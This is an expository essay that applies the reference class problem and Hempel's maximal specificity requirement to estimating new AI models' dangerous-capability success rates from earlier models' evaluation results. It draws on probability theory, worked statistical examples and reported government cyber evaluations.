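# The reference class problem and maximal specificity in estimating the risks of new AI models

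## Why does a new model's estimated risk depend on which earlier models it is grouped with?

People often estimate an event's probability from how often similar events happened before. The reference class problem is that the estimate depends on which earlier events they count as similar. An insurer estimating the chance that a driver will crash this year can count crashes among all drivers, drivers of the same age, or owners of the same make of car. The driver belongs to all three groups, but they will usually give different figures. Since the nineteenth century, philosophers and statisticians have argued about which group to use. Anyone who uses tests of older AI models to estimate what a new model will do faces the same choice.

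### What evaluators test, and how often

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. With suitable software, they can run commands, call tools and work through a task over many steps. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether such a model can do something, such as break into a company's network, that would help a person cause serious harm.

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, say that evaluators should design such a test by starting from the decision it will inform, such as whether to release the model. Evaluators should then choose a threat, narrow it to concrete scenarios, identify the ability an attacker would most need, and set the level at which that ability becomes dangerous. In the paper's worked example, the threat is a software developer at a power plant or similar site who turns against it. The ability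 is moving between machines on the site's network, and the threshold is reached when a model succeeds 10% of the time at writing code that does this and causes damage.

A threshold of that kind needs a rate, because a model that succeeds at a task once may fail at it the next time. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) draws on 60,000 runs collected on a standard set of software-repair tasks. It reports that runs often diverge within the first few percent of the text the model produces, and that these small differences grow into different strategies. Evaluators therefore repeat the attempt and count the successes. The dangerous-capability rate is the share of attempts in which a model completes a task chosen to indicate a dangerous ability, under stated test conditions.

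Counting costs money. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts the cost of running one model once through that same set of repair tasks at several hundred dollars. For a related set of longer-running tasks, the figure is more than $2,200 for the most expensive model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one full-length run cost roughly $85 with either of two recent Anthropic models, and each model's result is generally an average over ten runs.

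Ten runs at $85 each cost $850, which a government institute can afford, so the cost of one test can't be the whole explanation. Time also matters. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators get days rather than weeks with a model before its release; AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators who wait for the public version may face limits on how many requests they can send, which can prevent them from getting a statistically significant result. The simulated attack is also one of many tests. In the same comparison, AISI made five attempts at each of 70 shorter cyber tasks.

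Five or ten attempts are enough to detect only large differences. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents (the software that lets a model act on a computer), estimates that detecting the effect of a model upgrade on the one task it studied would take about 21 runs of each version. Telling apart different agents built on the same model would take 39 to 113 runs of each.

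Evaluators therefore compare a new model's few results with those of its predecessors. AISI described GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, partly in terms of which older models it matched. An evaluator could easily go on to use the older models' success rates as an estimate for the new one, which philosophers call direct inference.

### From a frequency to a single case

In *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, Thorn uses the term "direct inference" for reasoning from a frequency in a class to a probability for one member of it. In Thorn's example, 5% of dogs have fleas, so a person who knows nothing else may conclude that the neighbour's dog, Flint, has fleas with probability 0.05. This is a single-case probability, the probability of one particular event or fact. Dogs are the reference class, the group whose observed frequency is used as the probability for the single case.

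Flint is also a dachshund, a small dog and a brown dog. If fleas are rarer among dachshunds than among brown dogs, the same form of reasoning gives two incompatible probabilities that Flint has fleas. More data on both groups would make each probability more precise but would not remove the conflict. Philosophers disagree about whether some theory of what probability is can remove it.

Thorn writes about dogs and urns, and mentions insurance, weather forecasting and medical diagnosis as fields that rely on direct inference. The same reasoning extends straightforwardly to AI models, though Thorn does not apply it to them. The single case is the new model's next attempt at a task, and the candidate reference classes are groups of earlier models.

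### Four rates for one new model

In an invented example, six earlier models have each made 100 attempts at the same cyber task under the same conditions. Three come from developer A and three from developer B. Some of the six use extended reasoning, which means they write out long intermediate working before they act.

| Earlier model | Developer | Extended reasoning | Successes in 100 attempts |
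|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A | no | 2 |
| A2 | A | no | 4 |
| A3 | A | yes | 18 |
| B1 | B | no | 3 |
| B2 | B | yes | 25 |
| B3 | B | yes | 32 |

Developer A now has a new model that uses extended reasoning. Evaluators have had time for ten attempts, all of which failed. Ten or fifteen attempts is normal for the long AISI test, so the hundred for each earlier model is generous by that standard. The evaluators want the probability that the new model succeeds on its next attempt, and the earlier results give at least four answers.

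| Reference class | Successes | Rate | Chance of ten straight failures at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six earlier models | 84 of 600 | 14% | 22% |
| Developer A's models | 24 of 300 | 8% | 43% |
| Models with extended reasoning | 75 of 300 | 25% | 6% |
| A's models with extended reasoning | 18 of 100 | 18% | 14% |

The new model belongs to all four classes, and all four estimates are calculated correctly, but the highest is about three times the lowest. If the evaluators adopted the 10% threshold from Gekker and colleagues' example, the model would fall below it when grouped with developer A's models and above it in the other three groupings.

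A's models probably share training data, methods and staff, so the new one may resemble them. But two of the three don't use extended reasoning, and the 8% average describes none of them because A1 and A2 are well below it and A3 is well above. Extended reasoning seems to matter a lot for this task, since the worst model that has it succeeded 18 times and the best model without it succeeded 4 times. But two of the three reasoning models come from developer B, and both did better than A3. Counting all six models gives the largest sample but ignores everything known about the new model except that it is a model attempting the task.

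The last row looks like the natural choice because it matches the new model on both features, but it contains only one model, A3. A hundred attempts are enough to estimate A3's own rate fairly well, at roughly 11% to 27% with 95% confidence. Even another thousand attempts by A3 wouldn't help estimate how much A's reasoning models differ from one another, because that requires data from more than one of them.

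An evaluator could also group models by release date, size, or the amount of computing they used per attempt, and must decide whether two versions of a model count as the same model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later checkpoint, a version of the model saved at a later point in its development, succeeded in 6 of 10. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size between two sets of ten runs. But the later checkpoint also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had managed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. An evaluator could combine the two checkpoints and report 9 successes in 20 on the 32-step attack, or treat them as two models, and the counts alone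 are not enough to decide between these options.

### What ten failures rule out

The new model's own record in the example is not enough to determine which rate to use. Its observed success rate is zero, but each of the four rates in the table is compatible with ten failures in a row, as the last column shows.

A short calculation makes this exact. Suppose that the model's true rate is *p* and that the attempts are independent of one another. The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − *p*, so the chance that ten fail is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. The larger *p* is, the smaller that chance. Setting it equal to 5% gives the highest rate at which ten failures would still be no rarer than one time in twenty:

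*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Statisticians call this the exact one-sided 95% upper confidence bound. A method that always calculates the bound this way will give one at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time, but this does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 26%. All four estimates, including the 25% for reasoning models, are below the bound.

For *n* attempts without a success, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n* when *n* is large. The evaluators would need 36 straight failures to bring the bound below developer A's 8%, and 299 to bring it below 1%. At AISI's $85 a run, 299 runs would cost about $25,000 for one task and one model.

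The ten failures still favour the lower estimates, because they are nearly eight times as probable if the true rate is 8% as they are if it is 25%. But they don't by themselves determine how far an estimate should move from the earlier models' record, and the statistical methods for combining the failures with that record make their own assumptions.

Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that a developer who reads zero observed events as zero probability has a reason to collect little data, since fewer trials make it likelier that none shows the event. They call this kind of manoeuvre risk hacking. Using the upper bound removes this incentive, because after a single failed attempt the observed rate is 0% but the bound is 95%. Gasiola and colleagues are discussing the choice between interpretations of probability, but developers could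 manipulate the estimate in the same way if they were free to choose the reference class. In the invented example, developer A would have an obvious reason to prefer the class that gives 8%.

### The rate in a test, the rate in use and the chance of harm

People use "risk" for three quantities that can differ widely. The first is how often the model completes the task in the test. The second is how often people who try to use the model for the real version of that task will succeed. The third is the chance that someone is harmed as a result.

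The rate in use can be lower than the rate in the test. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off a security alarm, so AISI does not conclude from its results that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The rate in use can also be higher, because evaluators may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than its later users will (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process in each run, and expects it would have done better with a higher limit.

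The chance of a success depends greatly on the number of attempts. If attempts are independent and the success rate stays at 8%, a user who tries ten times has a 57% chance of at least one success. At 25% per attempt, the chance is 94%. A developer who reports the rate per attempt and a critic who reports the chance of any success in ten attempts may be describing the same results.

The chance of harm depends on factors that no test of the model measures: how many people want to carry out such an attack, whether they could do it without the model, how well their targets defend themselves, and what a successful attack would destroy. Ziosi and colleagues stress that capability tests measure what a model can do and cannot measure risk by themselves. They also find little guidance on how to use test results in a broader risk model.

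The estimated risk can also depend on how the event is defined. Gasiola and colleagues distinguish the chance that a single interaction with an AI system causes harm from the chance that at least one interaction does so within a year. If each interaction has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, and people have ten million independent interactions with the system in a year, the chance of harm that year is above 99.9%.

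Results from earlier models are the most direct evidence about the rate in the test, because the new model faces the same task under the same conditions. They are evidence about the rate in use only to the extent that the test conditions resemble those in which people will use the model. In the invented example, an evaluator who settled on 18% for the next attempt would still have to decide whether A3's hundred attempts, in a network without defenders, belong in the same reference class as an attack on a defended network.

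## Does any theory of probability escape the reference class problem?

Insurers and doctors faced this choice long before AI evaluators did. The English logician John Venn, whose book on probability first appeared in 1866, described John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. Both statistics can be true, because English people with tuberculosis may be a small part of each group. Nearly all of them might die in Madeira, or nearly all might recover, so the two statistics don't settle whether Smith should go.

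Developer A's models and the models with extended reasoning overlap in the same way. Venn expected the average for a group in the overlap to fall between the two classes' averages in most cases, as A3's 18% does between 8% and 25%, but the averages don't guarantee this. He advised picking a class whose members resemble the individual in as many respects as possible, while keeping enough cases for a stable average. He thought the statistics supported no conclusion about John Smith himself, because an average is a fact about a series of people.

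Venn also saw that people would exploit the choice of reference class. An insurer could charge John Smith by either table and break even in the long run, as long as clients didn't pick their own table. Once consumptives noticed that declaring their illness made a policy for Madeira cheaper, they would all declare it, and the death rate among the remaining English clients would rise. Developer A has a similar incentive to the consumptives, because it has an interest in the class that gives 8%.

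### Reichenbach's narrowest class and von Mises's refusal

The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach, whose statement of the problem became the standard one, asks in *Probability and Induction*, a chapter of a 1938 book, how likely a forty-year-old man with tuberculosis is to die. Men of forty and people with tuberculosis have different death rates. Reichenbach recommends using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, which here is forty-year-old men with tuberculosis, or a narrower class still if the doctor takes an X-ray. The doctor can ignore features that don't change the rate, such as the first letter of the patient's name.

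He defends this by counting correct predictions. If half the cases in a class have some outcome, a person who always predicts it is right half the time. If the class splits into two equal parts with rates of 25% and 75%, predicting "no" in the first and "yes" in the second is right 75% of the time.

For Reichenbach, the number still describes the class. He calls the statement about the patient a posit, a statement we treat as true in order to act. The frequency in the class gives the posit its weight, much as the odds determine what a bet is worth. He accepts that the weight therefore depends on what we know.

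Reichenbach's advice doesn't specify how many attempts, or how many models, are needed for statistics to be reliable. The narrowest of the four classes in the invented example holds a hundred attempts, but all by one model. The new model's own ten attempts form an even narrower class, with a success rate of zero. Later writers have proposed several rules for balancing narrowness against reliability.

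The mathematician Richard von Mises drew a stricter conclusion in his 1940 address *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, arguing that no event has a probability by itself. He defined probability only within what he called a *Kollektiv*, an endless sequence of observations that meets two conditions. The share of each result must settle towards a limit, which is its probability, and nobody must be able to change that limit by using earlier results to choose which observations to count. (A gambler who bets only after three losses in a row does no better than one who bets every time.) Yap, writing about how to teach the subject, retells von Mises's example of "Mr. X", a man of forty whose insurer works with a death rate of 0.011. For von Mises, that figure is a property of the group of insured men, and Mr. X as an individual has no defined probability of dying.

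Von Mises supported this by pointing out that such a man belongs to many groups with different death rates. The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad (1937) replied that this argument bears on a different point. He argued that if "probability" means a limit in a sequence, a single person can't have one, even if he belongs to only one group. Broad was right to separate the two issues, because von Mises's definition rules out single-case probabilities by itself, while the multitude of groups is a problem for anyone who wants them. An evaluator who has to decide about one model wants a single-case probability, and von Mises's refusal to allow one leaves the evaluator with nothing to use.

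### Hájek's argument that every theory has the problem

Philosophers have usually treated the reference class problem as a defect of frequentism, the view that probabilities are frequencies. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the rival theories have the same problem. He separates two questions. The metaphysical question is whether there is any fact about what an event's probability is, given that the figure changes with how we classify the event. The epistemological question is which figure should guide someone who must form a belief or make a decision. Answering one question can leave the other open. For example, if somebody proved that 8% and 25% were both valid probabilities, the evaluators still wouldn't know which to act on.

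Hájek then examines the main theories of probability and finds that each has some versions that face the problem and others that seem to avoid it. The versions that face it are informative, in that they constrain what people may reasonably believe and do. He calls those that seem to avoid it "no-theory" theories, because they leave it unclear why probability should be a guide to life. We can test this claim on the new model's next attempt.

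Frequentists who count actual cases need a class to count in, so for them the four rates in the table are four different probabilities. Those who use an imagined endless sequence have to specify the sequence, which could be attempts with this one prompt or attempts with whatever prompts users write. They also have to specify its order, because rearranging a sequence with infinitely many successes and infinitely many failures can make the share of successes approach any limit. Von Mises avoids the problem by not assigning probabilities to single cases, so his theory gives no guidance about them.

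In the classical theory, which Pierre-Simon Laplace made famous, the probability of success is the share of equally possible outcomes that are successes. If the outcomes are success and failure, the new model's probability of success is 1/2. If they are success, failure to get into the network, and failure after getting in, it is 1/3. Listing the outcomes more carefully doesn't help, as Bas van Fraassen showed with an imaginary factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. The probability that a cube's sides are shorter than half a metre is 1/2 if all lengths are equally possible, but 1/8 if all volumes are. A classical theorist can insist that only one set of outcomes is truly equally possible, but an evaluator would still need a method for finding it.

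Logical theorists treat probability as the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis. In a system that Rudolf Carnap developed, the probability that the next attempt succeeds after *s* successes in *n* attempts is

(*s* + λ/2) / (*n* + λ)

where λ sets how slowly experience overrides an initial even split between success and failure. After ten failures, the formula gives 8% if λ is 2 and 25% if λ is 10. Logic doesn't determine λ, and it doesn't determine what to count either. With λ at 2, adding the six hundred attempts by earlier models to the new model's ten gives 14%. John Maynard Keynes held that people can perceive some relations of support directly. That avoids the formula, but two evaluators who perceive different degrees of support have no way to settle their disagreement.

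Karl Popper and other propensity theorists locate probability in the world, as the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome. If a set-up is a repeatable kind of situation, someone has to say which kind, and a model with twice the computing budget may belong to a different one. If the set-up is instead the whole state of the world just before the attempt, it will never recur, so an evaluator cannot measure its tendency from other attempts. A theorist may also say only that each attempt has a propensity, but this gives the evaluator no way to learn its size.

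Subjectivists treat probabilities as credences, or degrees of belief. Bruno de Finetti required only that credences be coherent, which means that they obey the rules of probability and so can't commit their holder to a set of bets that loses whatever happens. Devanesan (2023) points out in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* that a person can coherently be 99% sure that the sun will explode tomorrow, provided that they are 1% sure it won't. De Finetti's theory avoids the reference class problem, but it would let an evaluator assign the new model any rate at all. Most subjectivists therefore add that credences should follow known frequencies, and then they need to say which frequencies.

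Hájek's dilemma seems sound against these versions. It is weakest against the subjectivist, who can object that a theory may be useful without telling people what to believe at the start. The Bayesian reply to Hájek builds on that objection.

### Conditional probability as the basic notion

Hájek thinks that the metaphysical problem has an answer. Textbooks start with unconditional probabilities and define the probability of *A* given *B* from them:

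P(*A* | *B*) = P(*A* and *B*) / P(*B*)

Hájek reverses the order and treats P(*A* | *B*) as basic. The probability of success then has no value until a condition is specified, just as the distance to Paris has no value until a second place is named. P(success | a model by developer A) and P(success | a model with extended reasoning) are different quantities, so they can have different values without conflicting.

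There are reasons to like this apart from the reference class problem. The probability of success given that somebody runs the model with a certain prompt may be 18% even if nobody will ever use that prompt. If the probability that somebody uses it is zero or undefined, the textbook formula gives no answer.

So the proposal removes the appearance of contradiction and makes the problem clearer, but it doesn't make the evaluators' task any easier. Hájek concedes that the epistemological problem remains. The usual advice is to condition on everything known about the new model, including its size, its release date, and the facts that developer A built it, that it uses extended reasoning and that it failed ten times. This defines a single probability but doesn't give its value. No earlier model matches the new one in every respect, so no observed frequency measures that probability. To estimate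 it, the evaluators must decide which facts they can safely ignore, and in doing so they choose a reference class.

### Does a Bayesian have the problem?

A subjective Bayesian, who starts from credences and revises them by Bayes's theorem as evidence comes in, can reply that this gives frequencies too much weight. They have exactly one credence that the next attempt will succeed, given everything they know. Frequencies in various classes are part of the evidence, and no rule requires anyone to adopt one of them as their credence. In *Epidemiological Evidence*, Jonathan Fuller (2020) similarly suggests that a doctor can use the rate in a population as a prior probability, the starting credence, and revise it using independent evidence about the patient.

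The Bayesian is right that a coherent person never holds 8% and 25% at once, but two coherent people can still disagree. Suppose two evaluators agree that the new model's true success rate is either 8% or 25%. The first thinks the two rates equally probable. The second gives more weight to the model's extended reasoning and thinks 25% nine times as probable as 8%. Both correctly apply Bayes's theorem to the ten failures, which favour 8% by nearly eight to one. The first ends up 89% sure that the rate is 8% and gives the next attempt a 10% probability of success. The second ends up only 46% sure that the rate is 8% and gives the next attempt a 17% probability of success.

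Neither has made an error by subjective Bayesian standards. They disagree about which earlier models the new one resembles, and their priors reflected that disagreement before there was any data to update on. After thirty straight failures, both would put the probability of success at about 8%. The Bayesian therefore does face the reference class problem, but only temporarily. It is worst when attempts are few, which is when evaluators most want to borrow from earlier models.

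### Fuller and Devanesan on individual patients

Fuller's proposal about priors is a footnote to a larger argument about what a patient's risk means. In his main example, 3% of a low-risk population will have a heart attack within ten years, or 2% if they all take a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. Doctors tend to treat the 3% as a property of each patient. On that view, a patient is like a hundred-sided die with three grey faces, and we could work out the die's tendency to land on grey by examining it.

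Fuller argues that a better comparison is a ball drawn from an urn in which 3% of the balls are grey. The 3% is a fact about the urn and isn't specific to this ball. Heart attacks may not involve any real chance, because the mechanism that produces them might be deterministic. Even if patients do have propensities of their own, the average may fit few of them, since observed rates of heart attack or stroke range from under 1% to over 50% across common subgroups. Fuller concludes that doctors should read the 3% as the credence it is rational to hold when the population's rate is their only evidence.

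Devanesan replies that the doctor still has to do the hard part, which is working out the final number, even if we call that number a credence. A patient may also smoke, have diabetes or be an athlete, and each of those groups has its own rate. In one of Devanesan's examples, a patient takes two drugs whose separate effects are known. The effects might add up, cancel out or do harm together, and Devanesan holds that no credence would be rational to adopt without evidence about how they interact.

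That last claim is too strong, because the doctor still has to treat the patient and will act as if some outcomes were more likely than others. But Devanesan is right on the main point. Fuller explains what the 3% means once a doctor has settled on it, while Devanesan asks why the doctor should use 3% and not the rate for smokers. Fuller partly concedes this at the end of the paper, granting that the credence still reflects a fact about the population and not about the person. UC Irvine's *Epidemiological Medicine* (2026), the notice of a talk by Fuller, still lists the use of population results in individual care among the puzzles that need philosophical work.

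Devanesan looks for the solution in causal models, which estimate a patient's propensity from the causes of the outcome instead of from group averages. *The propensity theory* (2007) also claims to solve the problem, using Judea Pearl's approach to causation. A good causal model would tell the doctor how the two drugs interact. For an AI model, the equivalent would be an account of how training and computing budget produce success at the task, precise enough to yield a rate. But evaluators would have to fit this account to data from earlier models, so they would have to decide which of those models work in the same way as the new one. According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, people who make many predictions at once may have better prospects of solving the problem, though not for any one individual.

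### A model's own chance and our uncertainty about it

An evaluator with access to a model can run it many times, whereas Fuller's doctor cannot send the same patient through the same ten years again. If the evaluator holds fixed the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its prompt and tools, and its sampling settings (which control how randomly it picks each next piece of text), then each run has the same chance of success, just as each toss of a die has the same chance of landing on six. Devanesan notes that a hundred tosses of one die are a good guide to that die, and that the trouble in medicine arises because the members of a population differ.

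The invented example contains both situations. A3's hundred attempts are tosses of one die, and the 18% estimates how that die is weighted. The 25% for models with extended reasoning is an average over three dice with observed rates of 18%, 25% and 32%. The new model is another die, which the evaluators have tossed ten times. "The probability that it succeeds" may mean either how this die is weighted or how confident somebody is about the next toss. Von Mises could accept the model's own chance as the limit of its success rate over an endless run of attempts, and Popper could call it the propensity of the set-up. A subjectivist would treat that chance as an unknown quantity about which people can have credences.

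This chance still depends on how the attempt is described. Software usually generates its "random" choices from a starting number called a seed. Given the seed and everything else about the computer and the simulated network, an attempt may be bound to succeed or fail. The 18% chance applies to attempts with the same weights, prompt and settings but different seeds. Hájek's point about conditional probability therefore holds here too, but the evaluators can now state the condition and reproduce it.

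Two evaluators can give the same probability for the next attempt while knowing very different amounts about the model's chance. Suppose one is certain the chance is 18%, while the other thinks it equally likely to be 4%, like A2's rate, or 32%, like B3's.

| Event | Certain that the chance is 18% | Split evenly between 4% and 32% |
|---|---|---|
| The next attempt succeeds | 18% | 18% |
| At least one of the next ten succeeds | 86% | 66% |
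| The next attempt succeeds, after ten failures | 18% | 5% |

The certain evaluator has no reason to change the estimate after ten failures, which are not unusual at that rate, but the divided evaluator is by then 97% sure that the chance is 4%. A report that gave only "18%" would leave out this difference.

Statisticians separate the two sources of uncertainty with a formula for the variance, a measure of spread, of a single outcome. Write *p* for the model's chance and score a success as 1 and a failure as 0:

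variance of the outcome = average of *p*(1 − *p*) + variance of *p*

The first term is variation between attempts, and the second is uncertainty about the chance. Both evaluators have a total of 0.148, which is all variation between attempts for the certain one, but 0.128 variation between attempts and 0.020 uncertainty about the chance for the divided one. Because the totals are equal, one attempt can't show which evaluator is better informed, but a series of attempts can.

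More attempts by the new model reduce only the uncertainty about its chance. If that chance is near 18%, a thousand attempts would usually be enough to estimate it to within two or three percentage points, but the outcome of attempt 1,001 would remain nearly as uncertain as before. The earlier models' records also affect only the uncertainty about the chance. They can make a chance of 4% or 32% more plausible before the new model has made many attempts, and how much they should do so depends on which of those models count as similar.

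## What does Hempel's requirement of maximal specificity demand?

The philosopher of science Carl Hempel came to the reference class problem by asking how a scientist can explain a single event, such as a patient's recovery, when the relevant laws give only probabilities. His answer includes the requirement of maximal specificity. Roughly, a statistical explanation may not use a class if the case is known to belong to a narrower one where the event has a different probability. Hempel published versions of the requirement in 1962, 1965 and 1968, and they differ on what to do when nobody knows the probability in the narrower class. A new AI model always raises that difficulty, because it differs from its predecessors in ways whose effects nobody has measured.

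### Two explanations for opposite outcomes

For Hempel, explaining an event means showing that it was to be expected, given certain laws and circumstances. If the law has no exceptions, the explanation is a deduction. All sodium salts turn a flame yellow and rock salt is a sodium salt, so a crystal of rock salt turns the flame yellow. If the law is statistical, the premises only make the event probable. Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), calls this an inductive-statistical explanation. In its simplest form it runs:

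P(*G* | *F*) = *r*, and *b* is an *F*; so, with probability *r*, *b* is a *G*.

P(*G* | *F*) is the long-run share of *F*s that are *G*s, and *b* is the individual case. Hempel accepts such an argument as an explanation only if this share, *r*, is close to 1, but he sets no minimum because any figure would be arbitrary.

Hempel's main example is John Jones, who has a streptococcal infection, takes penicillin and recovers quickly. If 95% of patients who take penicillin for such an infection recover quickly, we would expect Jones to do so. But some streptococcal strains resist penicillin. If Jones has one of these, and 96% of patients with a resistant strain don't recover quickly even with penicillin, an argument of the same form makes it almost certain that he won't recover quickly.

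Both arguments have true premises, but their conclusions contradict each other. Hempel calls this the ambiguity of statistical explanation. It can't happen with deductions, because two valid deductions with contradictory conclusions can't both have true premises. The ambiguity undermines the claim to have explained anything, since a doctor could have "explained" either outcome of Jones's illness equally well.

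### The 1965 rule and what it depends on

A rival argument may exist without anybody being able to state it, for instance if Jones's strain is resistant but no laboratory has tested it. Hempel's rule doesn't remove that kind of ambiguity. It applies when the premises of both arguments belong to what scientists accept at the time. Hempel writes *K* for the set of all accepted statements, whether or not they are true. The 1965 version of the rule places this condition on an explanation that uses the class *F*:

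If *K* and the premises together imply that *b* is in *F*₁ and that *F*₁ is a subclass of *F*, they must also imply a probability statement P(*G* | *F*₁) = *r*₁. The value *r*₁ must equal *r* unless P(*G* | *F*₁) = *r*₁ is a theorem of probability theory.

A doctor who explains Jones's recovery by citing a 95% recovery rate must consider every narrower class that Jones belongs to according to accepted knowledge. That knowledge must include the recovery rate in each of those classes, and each rate must also be 95%.

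The exception covers rates that follow from mathematics alone. When someone asks why Jones recovered quickly, *K* already includes the fact that he did. *K* therefore places him in the class of penicillin patients who recovered quickly, where the rate of quick recovery is 100% by definition. Without the exception, rates like this would disqualify every statistical explanation of an event that people already know about.

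Whether the explanation of Jones's recovery meets the requirement depends on what *K* contains. If the doctors know only about the infection, the penicillin and the 95% quick-recovery rate, it does. Suppose a laboratory report then shows that the strain is resistant, and *K* also includes the 4% quick-recovery rate for such strains. The explanation now fails because Jones belongs to a narrower class with a different rate. If he recovered quickly anyway, *K* can no longer explain it, because 4% is far from 1. The report changes only what the doctors know, not Jones's illness. Hempel concludes that a statistical explanation is always relative to some *K*.

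An explanation can survive further knowledge about a case. Hempel, in *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness in Probabilistic Explanation* (1968), imagines that 90% of people infected with the malaria parasite develop malaria, while 95% of people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene don't. Jones is infected and has the gene, and 95% of people with both don't develop malaria. If Jones fell ill, the infection couldn't explain it, because only 5% of people with both develop malaria. If he stayed well, the gene could explain it, and the explanation needn't mention the infection, because adding it leaves the 95% unchanged.

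The 1965 version requires rates for many narrower classes, and sometimes a theory can supply them all. Ten milligrams of the radioactive gas radon will almost certainly decay to between 2.4 and 2.6 milligrams in 7.64 days. Scientists may also know the sample's temperature, pressure and surroundings, but according to physics none of these affects the decay, so the probability is the same in all those narrower classes. But if somebody measured the sample an hour before the end and found 2.7 milligrams left, the final amount would be very unlikely to fall in that range, and an explanation that ignored the measurement would fail.

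### The objections and the 1968 revision

Medicine has no theory that rules out so much at once. The 1965 version requires *K* to contain a recovery rate for every class defined by facts about Jones, such as his height, blood type and employer. Gerald Massey objected that this demanded an unreasonable number of laws. Taken literally, the rule would reject nearly every statistical explanation that doctors give.

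Humphreys argued in *Statistical Ambiguity and Maximal Specificity* (1968) that even trivial facts would disqualify an explanation. In Hempel's version of the objection, Jones belongs to some group of exactly four people who are infected and have the sickle-cell gene. The share of the four who escape malaria can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1, so it can't be 95%. Since almost anyone belongs to a group like this, almost every explanation would be disqualified.

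Ryszard Wójcicki found that the rule could also favour the wrong argument. Suppose that *K* doesn't say whether Jones is allergic to penicillin, and that 96% of allergic patients fail to recover quickly. Jones automatically belongs to the class of everyone who is allergic or is Jones, and adding one person to a large class leaves the 96% unchanged. The rule then rules out the 95% for penicillin patients in general and allows an explanation of why Jones didn't recover quickly that relies on this contrived class.

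Hempel replied that a probability statement can explain something only if it is lawlike, meaning that it has the form of a law of nature, whether or not it is true. A law concerns a kind of thing or event that could recur indefinitely. Hempel proposed two conditions for the descriptions in lawlike statements. A description must not limit a class to finitely many members by logic alone, as a list of four names does. It also must not apply to a named individual by logic alone, as "is allergic or is Jones" applies to Jones.

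Hempel admitted that these conditions weren't sufficient. Suppose a class consists of flea jumps examined before the year 2000 and kangaroo jumps not examined by then. The class meets both conditions, but we could measure any number of the flea jumps without learning anything about the length of the kangaroo jumps.

Hempel rewrote the rule because his colleague Richard Grandy found that it didn't remove the ambiguity. Suppose that of every 91 patients, 9 recover, while 1 tall patient and 81 short patients don't. Of the 10 who are tall or recovered, 90% recovered. Of the 90 who are short or recovered, 90% didn't. According to *K*, Jones belongs to both of these classes, which implies that he recovered. The only narrower class he belongs to according to *K* is therefore the class of recovered patients, and its 100% recovery rate is ignored under the exception for mathematical truths. So both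 arguments satisfy the rule, although they lead to opposite predictions about whether Jones recovered.

The 1968 version considers only descriptions of the case for which *K* contains a lawlike probability of the outcome. It ignores descriptions that logically settle the outcome. Hempel calls the remaining descriptions "statistically relevant", although some of them may make no difference to the probability. An explanation that uses class *F* must then satisfy two conditions:

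- When we combine as many of these descriptions as possible without settling the outcome, *K* must contain the probability for the combined class, and it must equal *r*. If there are several such combinations, this applies to each.
- Any class narrower than *F* for which *K* contains a probability must also have the probability *r*.

The first condition blocks Grandy's example. "Tall or recovered" and "short or recovered" together imply that the patient recovered, so they can't be combined, and each counts as a maximal combination by itself. Their recovery rates are 90% and 10%, and no explanation can match both. The revision also meets Massey's objection, because Jones's employer no longer matters if nobody has a recovery rate for patients who work for that employer.

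Henry Kyburg, who had already been developing his own theory of how to choose among reference classes, continued the debate in *More on Maximal Specificity* (1970). Hempel commented on a draft of the paper.

### Explaining a recovery and predicting one

Hempel's rule began as an aid to prediction as well as explanation. Under the requirement of total evidence, a name Hempel took from Carnap, anyone estimating a probability must use everything they know. Nobody had an inductive logic powerful enough to calculate a probability from so much information, so in 1962 Hempel proposed, as a rough substitute, using the narrowest class for which the evidence supplies a statistical law.

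Hempel also gave a case in which the substitute fails. Suppose that 99.99% of *F*s are *G*s and that *b* is an *F*. We also know that *b* is an *H*, and that none of the 10,000 other *H*s examined so far was a *G*. No accepted law gives the probability that an *H* is a *G*, so the substitute lets us ignore those 10,000 cases and expect *b* to be a *G*. Hempel said that the cases must cast serious doubt on that conclusion, so the requirement of total evidence remained indispensable.

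In 1965 Hempel still thought that predictions in science appeared to follow the rule of maximal specificity. Suppose 90% of *F*s are *G*s, 10% of *H*s are *G*s, and 85% of things that are both *F* and *H* are *G*s. Under this rule, the 85% figure overrides the other two for something that is both *F* and *H*.

By 1968 Hempel had decided that he had confused two questions. The first, which he now assigned to the requirement of total evidence, is how strongly to believe that Jones recovers. Everything we know bears on that, so the answer is 100% once we have seen him recover. The second, which he assigned to maximal specificity, is how strongly the laws and circumstances led us to expect his recovery, and that answer is still 95%. Hempel regarded Reichenbach's rule of using the narrowest class with reliable statistics as an answer to the first question.

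Evaluators of a new model are asking the first question, because they want to know how likely the model is to succeed on its next attempt. Using maximal specificity to answer that question is therefore an adaptation that Hempel's 1968 account does not support.

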